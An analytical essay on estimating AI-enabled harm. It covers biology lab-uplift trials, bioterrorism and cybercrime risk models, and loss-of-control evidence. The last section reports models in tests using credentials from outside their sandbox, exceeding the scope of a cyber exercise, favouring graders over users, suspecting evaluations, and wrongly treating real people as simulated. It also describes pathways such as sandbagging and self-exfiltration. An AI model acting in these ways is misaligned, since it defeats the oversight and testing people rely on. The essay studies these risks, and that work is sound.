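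A large benefit at one step of a long task can also be hard to detect in a trial of the whole task. Suppose AI doubles the share of novices who plan an experiment correctly, from 40% to 80%, but only one in ten can carry out a correct plan. Overall success also doubles, but only from 4% to 8%. In two groups of 77 people, that means about three successes without AI and six with it, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. The same help with planning would be obvious in a study that tested planning alone.

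These are reasons not to treat either number as "the" uplift from AI. Batalis (2026), a biochemist, writes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that an evaluation shows how a model performs under particular conditions, and that wider claims need further evidence. In her example, a model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may or may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed.

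### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

People drew opposite lessons from the Active Site trial. Some thought it confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. Better models may make little difference if the first group is right, but the result could go out of date very quickly if the second is.

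*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis published in November by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found considerable support for the second view. It looked at the DNA assembly task, in which people first had to decide which of the supplied parts to use and by what method. They could make this decision entirely at the computer.

This step mattered more than the original analysis suggested. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 asked for materials and only 12 completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 of the 60 had used a combination and a method that could have worked in their last attempt. The other 31 were following plans that could not succeed, however well they carried them out. The original analysis had suggested that most people failed at the bench, because the trial's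 records listed 56 of the 60 as having asked for the right materials. Many of those 56 had asked for several parts, with the right ones among them.

The success rate at the bench therefore rises from 12 out of 56 (21%) to 12 out of 29 (41%). In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice. That fits the main results, since this was the only one of the five tasks on which the AI group did worse than the internet group (about 16% succeeded, against 18%).

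The 41% probably overestimates what the whole group could have done. People who planned well may also have been better at lab work, so those who planned badly might have failed even with good plans. These counts cover only the AI group, so they cannot show whether people without AI planned any better.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the older models handled poorly written questions much less well. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is a generous estimate for one task out of three, and a model's right answer helps only if the novice asks for it and follows it. But the estimate shows how much a correction that involves no laboratory skill could change the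 result.

Tacit knowledge may also be less of a barrier than it sounds. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) point out in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills from handling basic equipment, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, to diagnosing undocumented failures, which can take years to learn. They note that thousands of students, including some still at school, learn basic laboratory skills every year.

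Those students usually have teachers, so their success is weak evidence of what someone could do alone. The Active Site volunteers had no teachers, and their results support both sides. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Yet after eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, fewer than one in ten people in each group had completed the core tasks.

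### How much of this belongs in the risk cell

The Active Site trial does well on the three questions for placing a claim. The outcomes are clear because each task had a measured pass mark. People can agree on what counts as success without agreeing about the harm of biological weapons, since the tasks were harmless. Another laboratory could repeat the experiment using the published pass marks and analysis code.

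The interval is very wide for something in the risk cell, but researchers understand why. It is based on only nine successes and would narrow predictably with more. A trial with four times as many people, about 600, would roughly halve its width on a logarithmic scale. In the flood wall case, by contrast, hiring four times as many hydrologists might not have reduced the disagreement. A claim about how much mid-2025 models helped inexperienced volunteers with these tasks therefore belongs under risk, or close to it.

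Decision-makers usually want to know about today's models, and the trial's results are less useful for that. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that four new frontier models launched while the study was running. The study took four people more than a year of work and cost $1.9 million. By the time the results came out, many people who wanted the best available help would have been using a newer model.

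METR suggests linking slow trials to quick tests, as do Romero-Severson and colleagues. Researchers can give a new model a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, in a day or so. The organiser proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do. If scores and trial results moved together over several trials, a benchmark score could give a reasonable estimate of what people could do with a model that no trial had covered. One large trial cannot establish that relationship. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial has worrying results, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model and can run it themselves.

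The volunteers also differed from attackers in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Active Site paid them by the hour, limited them to four-hour sessions, and barred them from studying at home or asking an expert for help. A determined attacker would have none of these limits. But the volunteers were given an equipped laboratory and materials, and they did not have to combine separate tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

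Who the attacker is could matter a great deal, and no trial can draw a random sample of future attackers. In the Active Site trial, people who did better on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, but people who used the AI models more were not. The average for a group of mostly undergraduates is therefore a poor guide to how an unusually capable person would do, and a serious attack might need only one such person.

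The least studied question is how much AI helps people who are already skilled. AI may help experts more than novices, because experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, or it may help them less, because they need less help. The METR post calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Until such trials exist, how much AI helps experts belongs in the uncertainty cell, even though it may matter more than anything the novice trials have measured.

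## From measured help to expected harm

Suppose a later trial found that AI lets many more novices do the laboratory work. A government would still want to know how many more people might die as a result. That number also depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic, what else might stop them and how far the disease would spread. Researchers can estimate all of this but measure only part of it.

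### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, takes the calculation all the way from laboratory skill to deaths. The report, for the nonprofit research group GovAI, covers one narrow danger. An individual, or a group of up to five people, makes a virus without orders from a state or terrorist organisation and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The formula has six factors:

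expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with enough money to try.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also get past obstacles outside the laboratory, such as suppliers' checks and the police.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic.
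- D is the number of deaths if it does.

An uplift trial like Active Site's bears directly on L but provides little evidence about the rest. Righetti rates the evidence as high for A and D, medium for O, and low for L, R and E.

He estimates the first four factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. His tables give conflicting values for two of the inputs, so the ones below are those that come closest to his headline results without AI:

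| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Would get past other obstacles (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year (R) | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance of an attack per year | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

The three groups together have about a 0.77% chance of producing an attack in a given year. Righetti puts E at 20%, which makes the chance of an epidemic about 0.15% a year. With D at 2.5 million, that comes to roughly 3,800 expected deaths a year.

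Righetti's own figure, 2,000, is the median of 100,000 simulated results. He gives each input a range, and for each result a computer draws one value from every range and multiplies them. 90% of the results lie between 146 and 35,000. But expected harm, in the usual sense of probability times harm, is the mean, which a few very large results pull well above the median. If the results roughly follow a log-normal curve, as products of several uncertain factors often do, the mean would be about 8,000.

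### Where the inputs come from

Righetti estimates the number of people with relevant degrees by scaling American education statistics up to the world, and he estimates deaths from the history of natural pandemics. Both sources are reasonable, but the average death toll of a pandemic depends heavily on the worst ones. The main estimates he compares range from 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, and fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he leaves out pandemics that kill more than 100 million people.

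The share of people who would try is much harder to estimate. A database of attacks with unconventional weapons lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of those people apparently had a STEM degree. A researcher who went through such cases for Righetti judged that about two of the STEM graduates might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one. That suggests a rate of 0.01 attempts per million people per year. Righetti compares this with attempts by Americans to assassinate their president, which suggest a rate of about 0.1, and settles on 0.03 for STEM graduates.

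A rate based on two cases is very imprecise. If such attempts occur at random, a count of two is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of 0.24 to 7.2 over the same period, a thirtyfold range. Public records also miss cases. They show about one ricin incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year there intend to use the poison.

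Righetti estimates the chance that a release becomes an epidemic by multiplying three judgements: a 40% chance that a suitable known virus exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He withholds most of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. When he and others surveyed specialists and forecasters on whether such a virus exists, the answers fell into two clusters, so an average would match almost no one's view.

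Righetti's evidence ratings make Stirling's chart fairly easy to apply, although he does not use it himself. A is close to the risk cell, and L could move there with better trials. R and E belong under uncertainty, because there is no stable record of such attacks.

### What AI changes

Righetti then imagines AI that, in a trial, raises the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months from 1% to 11%. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security experts rates as satisfactory. In this scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and the median estimate of deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000. At the US government's value of about $8.75 million per life, the extra 12,000 deaths amount to roughly $100 billion a year.

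Mid-2025 models do not seem to have been that helpful, since even the upper end of Active Site's interval, measured on harmless tasks, was below 10 points.

Most of the increase also comes from assumptions that such a trial would not test. Righetti supposes that AI would double the success rate of biology PhDs and greatly raise that of people without STEM degrees. He also supposes that both groups without doctorates would be twice as likely to try, since people may be more tempted by something they expect to work. Adding his changes one at a time gives these results:

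| Assumption added | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.15% |
| 11% of STEM graduates can make the virus | 0.47% |
| 40% of biology PhDs and 1% of everyone else can too | 0.68% |
| People without doctorates are twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

The last figure is slightly above Righetti's 1.05% because this version multiplies the central values instead of running his simulation. The trial result alone would roughly triple the risk. Nearly half of the total increase would disappear if AI made nobody more willing to attack. Righetti's assumption that it would make people more willing is plausible, and he warns that leaving out such effects could badly underestimate the danger, but nobody has measured how large this effect would be.

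The added risk also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates from studies of past plots and a survey that, of would-be attackers who put in at least a month, about 32% would last three months and only 8% a year. AI that helps a novice succeed quickly would therefore add more risk than AI that helps over several years, which is a point in favour of short trials like Active Site's.

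By the same multiplication, if a company's safeguards denied AI help to nine out of ten would-be attackers, the yearly chance of an epidemic would fall from 1.13% to about 0.25%. Compulsory screening of orders for genetic material would lower O instead, and so reduce the risk from people who never use AI.

Righetti takes some of his evidence from a July 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median specialist thought only about 10% of STEM graduates could obtain the genetic material they would need, even without compulsory screening. Righetti treats this figure as too low for his purposes, because the question covered all STEM graduates and he needs the rate for the few who have already mastered the laboratory work. Several specialists also gave much higher figures.

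Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and entered their own numbers. With AI, their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Their agreement with his estimates is weaker support because they had read his draft first. Individual reviewers also disagreed sharply, which the medians don't show. For several inputs, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

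### What 77 forecasters expected

Another way to estimate the chance of an epidemic from a trial is to ask people for the probability directly. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe how the Forecasting Research Institute did this with 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists. Before the Active Site results came out, the forecasters predicted how many novices would complete the core tasks and estimated the chance of a large outbreak.

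The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to succeed, but the actual rates were 5% and 7%. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16% and 8%. These groups of forecasters were small, so the ranking may differ in another survey.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The estimate included both attacks and accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks. The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers varied by a factor of 200.

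In a follow-up survey, forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, five times the 5% rate in the internet-only group. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak in this scenario was 0.7%. If each outbreak kills 100,000 people, a rise from 0.3% to 0.7% adds 0.004 × 100,000 = 400 expected deaths a year.

The table shows how far that figure can move. It assumes, for illustration, that every forecaster would raise their estimate in the same proportion as the median, and the last column uses Righetti's average epidemic of 2.5 million deaths:

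| Starting estimate | Estimate with fivefold uplift | Added deaths a year, at 100,000 per outbreak | Added deaths a year, at 2.5 million per outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.012% | 7 | 170 |
| 0.3% | 0.7% | 400 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 2.3% | 1,300 | 33,000 |

These forecasters would all be looking at the same trial result. Yet a health department comparing the cost of a safeguard with the lives it might save could find it far too expensive or clearly worth the money, depending on which forecaster it asked.

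The forecasters expect a given uplift to increase risk less than Righetti does. They roughly doubled their risk estimate for a gain of 20 percentage points in the laboratory, whereas he multiplied his by seven for a gain of 10. This may be partly because the outbreaks they forecast include accidents, which would happen whether or not AI helps novices. They also did not expect such a large uplift soon. After they learned the real results, their median prediction for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

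Learning the results changed the forecasters' view of the danger only a little. Of the 65 who took part in the follow-up, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers about future trials were also much closer together. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign of growing consensus, but the forecasters had seen one another's predictions, and people can converge on a wrong answer.

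Predictions about a trial can be checked within months, but the outbreak estimates cannot. A chance of 0.3% a year means one outbreak in about 330 years, and 0.7% means one in about 140, so a 2028 without an outbreak is almost equally likely under both estimates. Accuracy in predicting the trial doesn't settle which outbreak estimate is right either, because the 15 people who predicted the trial best had a median outbreak estimate of 0.18%, not very different from everyone else's.

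### Cyberattacks leave a record

Criminals attack computers every day, and many victims report it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the FBI received 859,532 internet crime complaints in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. Righetti, by contrast, had about two relevant cases from three decades.

The total is still uncertain. The FBI figure counts only losses reported to the FBI. A global estimate cited by Anterola and colleagues puts the damage at around $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate scales up surveys of British businesses and American individuals, and includes spending on defense as well as losses.

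*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing emails to espionage by states. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. The starting values come from police, government and industry data, mostly from years when few criminals used AI.

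Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by asking cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular test problem. This was slow because each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single kind of attack. Of the 43 experts they approached, nine agreed to take part, and they covered only ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal a firm's data and demand payment. For the other eight kinds of attack, an AI model gave estimates in the role of five different experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

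With the AI of late 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine cases. But where human and simulated experts had judged the same attack, the humans expected a much larger increase, sometimes more than ten times as large. Their probabilities were fairly similar, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply, so if the numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars lost were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37.

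In the other two cases, attacks on large companies and espionage, AI appeared to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues think their method partly caused this result. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the starting data, which removed some of the rare, very large losses and lowered the mean. They advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

Anterola and colleagues used a similar formula for a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. They estimated that giving the public access to a model this capable would add $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. The estimate scales with the $500 billion total, so the uncertainty in that total alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion.

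Nearly three quarters of the added damage comes from phishing and other common attacks, and the calculation doesn't count any benefit defenders get from AI. If defenders used AI to prevent half the damage from these common attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. For biological weapons, the same researchers did not quantify the frequency of attacks or the harm because they found the evidence too thin.

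### A base rate that keeps moving

Data on cybercrime go back many years, but the old figures are going out of date. According to an International Monetary Fund report cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the size of extreme cyber losses quadrupled between 2017 and 2024, before most of the recent progress in AI. The paper argues that a shortage of skilled people has been the main limit on the number of attacks, and that AI is removing that limit.

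AI models have become much better at attacking networks and finding software flaws. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Anterola and colleagues report that no model had completed it by February 2026, but in April OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. A system of AI agents called TitanCA has also found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Defenders can repair such flaws once they know of them, so these figures measure what AI can do but not how much damage will follow.

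Criminals also change their methods. Murray and colleagues report that the ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and lock its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. They warn that data more than a year old may be out of date, though they often had to use older data because they had nothing better.

A changing rate can still count as risk if people can keep up with the changes. Accident rates drift, but a motor insurer sees new claims every week and can correct its prices before the error grows. Suppose a bank records 10,000 attempted frauds in a year. Chance alone would move that number by only about 2% either way, so the bank knows its current rate very well. But if a new AI model could put next year's total anywhere between 10,000 and 30,000, ten more years of old records would not narrow that range.

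By Stirling's criteria, common attacks over the next few months are close to the risk cell, while the effect of a model that criminals have not yet used belongs under uncertainty. Rare attacks on power or water systems also belong under uncertainty, because there are too few cases to show a trend. Estimates for cybercrime are easier to check than those for bioterrorism, since the bank will find out within a year how far off it was.

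Murray and colleagues set aside entirely new kinds of attack, which they call unknown unknowns. These belong under ignorance. They also had trouble with attacks that people can describe but nobody has carried out, such as unskilled hackers sabotaging a uranium plant. Because the starting number of attackers is zero, multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero, so someone has to invent the new number.

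### Can the evidence support the numbers?

Critics argue that these calculations are more precise than anyone's understanding of how the harm would come about. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research up to late 2024 and found that many studies of AI and biological weapons were speculative or poorly documented. It found no experiment that linked better access to information with the later stages of an attack. Its conclusion that the models of that time posed no immediate risk is out of date for current models, and Active Site has since tested laboratory work directly. But no experiment covers the whole chain, and none ever will, because that would mean carrying out an attack.

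The chain's structure can be wrong, as can its numbers. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages assumes that an attacker has to pass every one. If a hacker can get into a network either by phishing or through a software flaw, and each independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance of getting in is 19%. A model that includes only one of these routes would give 10%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that one hazard may involve a family of interacting scenarios, and warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores".

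Modellers accept much of this. Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree", which they cannot do with a general statement that AI increases the danger. Righetti has put his model online so that readers can change the inputs. His model is an attempt at the analysis of the whole chain that Peppin and colleagues themselves called for.

The reply is sound but limited. Anyone who doubts that AI would make people more willing to attack can see that removing this assumption lowers Righetti's result from about 1.1% to 0.7%. Readers can also find mistakes that nobody would have noticed in a purely verbal assessment. For example, one row in Righetti's summary table is labelled as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the figures are meant to be the share who would succeed.

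But readers cannot test a guess just because they can see it, and they cannot see all of the reasoning behind Righetti's value for E. Murray and colleagues point out that nuclear power and aviation improved their risk models over decades by learning from failures. Cybercrime is common enough that its models could improve in the same way if researchers keep comparing them with actual losses. Researchers have almost nothing to compare models of engineered epidemics with, and the reactor models show how wrong a confident figure can be when failures are rare.

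For biology, the models are more useful for comparing assumptions than for estimating deaths. An adviser could tell a minister that a 10-point gain in a laboratory trial would roughly triple the chance of an epidemic if the gain were limited to STEM graduates, and raise it about sevenfold if the gain extended to others and made people keener to try. The adviser should add that both estimates depend on a baseline that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

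## Loss of control: known outcomes without settled probabilities

Righetti had about two relevant cases from which to estimate how often people attempt a biological attack, but there are none for loss of control. AI systems have acted outside their instructions, in tests and on real computers, but people regained control in the cases made public.

People can describe what they fear from loss of control. For example, an AI system might copy itself to computers that its developer does not run, and people might be unable to find and shut down every copy. Almost everyone would agree that this would be bad. But there is no stable record from which to estimate its probability, so loss of control is the main candidate for Stirling's uncertainty cell.

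### Sudden and gradual routes

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates sudden from gradual loss of control. AI companies mostly test for the sudden kind, in which a system escapes human direction over a short period. In the gradual kind, people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back.

A common explanation for sudden loss of control is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes two forms. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the wording of its instructions but not their purpose. In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well during training but shows different priorities once it is deployed and capable enough to act on them.

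In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists eight more specific pathways. A model could quietly put less effort into safety research, which researchers call sandbagging, or sabotage particular safety projects. It could plant weaknesses in code, or corrupt training data, in ways that help a later misaligned model. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also sabotage research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments. In most of these cases, people would still appear to be in charge.

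Gradual loss of control doesn't require any system to misbehave. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes a loop that could contribute to it. Organisations ask AI for help with problems so complicated that they can't check the answers. Because they notice few errors, they trust the system more, supervise it less and use it for more decisions.

### What the tests measure

Developers look for early signs of misalignment by putting a model in a staged situation many times and counting how often it does something it shouldn't. One of Anthropic's tests uses a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

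| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These figures belong in the risk cell, or close to it, because Anthropic can define the behaviour and repeat the test. But they depend on which scenarios the testers wrote. If a model fails 31 of 1,000 scenarios, its failure rate is 3.1%. If the testers add another 1,000 in which it has no reason to look outside the sandbox, the rate falls to 1.55% without any change in the model.

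Rates can differ greatly between tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the 95% interval is about 11% to 35%.

Researchers also want to know why a model misbehaves, which is harder to measure. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's work and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. A model could learn to do what its users want, or it could learn to get high scores from the grader. Both aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart.

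Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often.

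This is good evidence that training can push a model towards pleasing its grader. It comes from one run without safety training, so it does not show how strongly a released model has this tendency. It also does not show that a model seeking high scores would try to escape human control. But if a tendency can shift during one training run, a rate measured at one stage may not hold at the next.

### When a model suspects a test

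The frequency of a behaviour in a staged test predicts its frequency in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. In 96% of cases in AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this result as part of a wider weakening of the properties that make models easy to monitor.

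A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic separately uses signals inside the model to judge whether test awareness shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness did so in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

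A short calculation shows why the missing estimate matters. Let s be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of bad behaviour when it does, and b its rate when it does not:

overall rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose the overall rate of misbehaviour is 3.1% and the model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios. If suspicion makes no difference, then b, the rate when the model does not suspect a test, is also 3.1%. If the model misbehaves only in the 4% of scenarios where it does not suspect a test, b is 3.1 ÷ 4, or about 78%. If the model suspected a test in only 43% of scenarios, b could be no higher than 5.4%. These percentages come from different tests, so the results are not estimates for Mythos 5.2, but they show that an overall rate reveals little about unsuspecting behaviour when nearly every scenario looks like a test.

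Suspicion that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the real people it was targeting were part of a simulation. If a model misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real, a test could overstate how badly it would behave in ordinary use. But Mythos 5 also often went ahead in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

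Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed the situation was simulated. This is sensible because a model that wrongly decides real people are simulated is dangerous whatever its motives. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because it might be behaving well only to pass.

The same problem makes it hard to explain improvement. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in follow-up work on the AISI exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that the improvement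 appeared in controlled tests. More runs of the same tests would make the rates more precise but not settle the disagreement.

The 25 experts AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether staged tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence. Their disagreement is one reason to classify the probability of loss of control as uncertainty, even though the test results themselves are close to risk.

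### What 10,000 clean runs can show

Statisticians call the 3/n limit on what clean trials can show the rule of three. It comes from the chance of n clean runs in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each run fails independently with probability p. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 clean runs, the bound is about 3 failures in 10,000 runs. A company that handles a million similar runs a day could still see up to about 300 failures a day. It would need three million clean runs to lower the bound to one in a million.

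The rule assumes that someone would notice every failure. If monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. The rule also assumes that future runs resemble the tests. If a model misbehaves only when it has access to a large sum of money, and no test gives it that access, ten million clean runs provide no evidence about that behaviour.

Even when failures have occurred, the rate depends on what people count as a run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of its own transcripts for unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It then found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had left out, and widened the search to about 481 million. The wider search found no others, which lowered the rate to one in 120 million.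 Most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they provide little evidence of what a model does when it can reach outside systems. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they should not be treated as independent.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the likelihood of behaviour too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Because some requests are much more likely than others to go wrong, they estimated the probability of a bad response separately for each request in a sample. This probability can be far too small to observe by running the request a few times. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the sample grows.

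They found a regular pattern. If we write the highest probability as 10 to the power of minus k, then k shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which k shrinks by a third:

| Number of requests | k | Chance that the worst request produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
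| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

A developer could measure the first two rows and use them to predict the rest. Jones and colleagues' forecasts held for samples up to a thousand times larger than the originals, for behaviour including giving dangerous chemical advice and choosing actions that would gain power. Unlike the rule of three, this method can predict failures that nobody has yet seen.

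But the method extends a known pattern to more requests of the same kind, so it cannot predict what a new model will do, or how a model will act once it detects that it is no longer in a test. It also predicts bad responses, which are far less severe than a catastrophe.

### There is only one world to observe

Loss of control would happen to a whole society rather than to a single run, so each trial is a year of that society's AI use. Suppose people have used highly capable AI agents for three years without losing control. If the chance of losing control were independent and the same each year, this record would rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly chances above 63%. That figure comes from solving (1 − p)³ = 0.05, because the rule of three is too rough for so small a sample.

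Those years would not be alike either, because the agents in the third year would be much more capable than those in the first. An old record of safe use could be as little help in predicting a new model's behavior as old river readings are in predicting floods in a changing climate.

Nuclear engineers and airlines improved their estimates by studying accidents. Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn this way from a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently removes its control over its future. People can still learn a good deal from smaller incidents about how models behave and which safeguards work, but not how often a small incident would grow into an unrecoverable one.

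Suppose a model makes a billion runs in a year and one in a million includes a serious attempt to evade control, giving 1,000 attempts. Monitoring stops 99% of them, which leaves ten. If each of these has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an unrecoverable loss of control, the yearly probability is 0.001%. If the chance is one in 100, the yearly probability is almost 10%. Developers might measure the rate of attempts and the share stopped by monitoring fairly well and still have estimates of the yearly probability that differ by a factor of about 10,000.

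### What a rating of "low" rests on

Developers have to decide whether to release models even though they cannot put a reliable number on this danger. Anthropic uses verbal ratings. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's later ratings were as follows:

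| Date | Main model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the August change in its rating to increased uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests. The rating thus reflects both how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is and how sure it is of that judgement. These can change separately, since a company might think the danger has not grown but become less confident that it would notice if it had.

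The test results do not determine the rating either. Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5, yet both models were rated "low".

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably cannot get around the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Others are that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", and that if such misalignment existed, people would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

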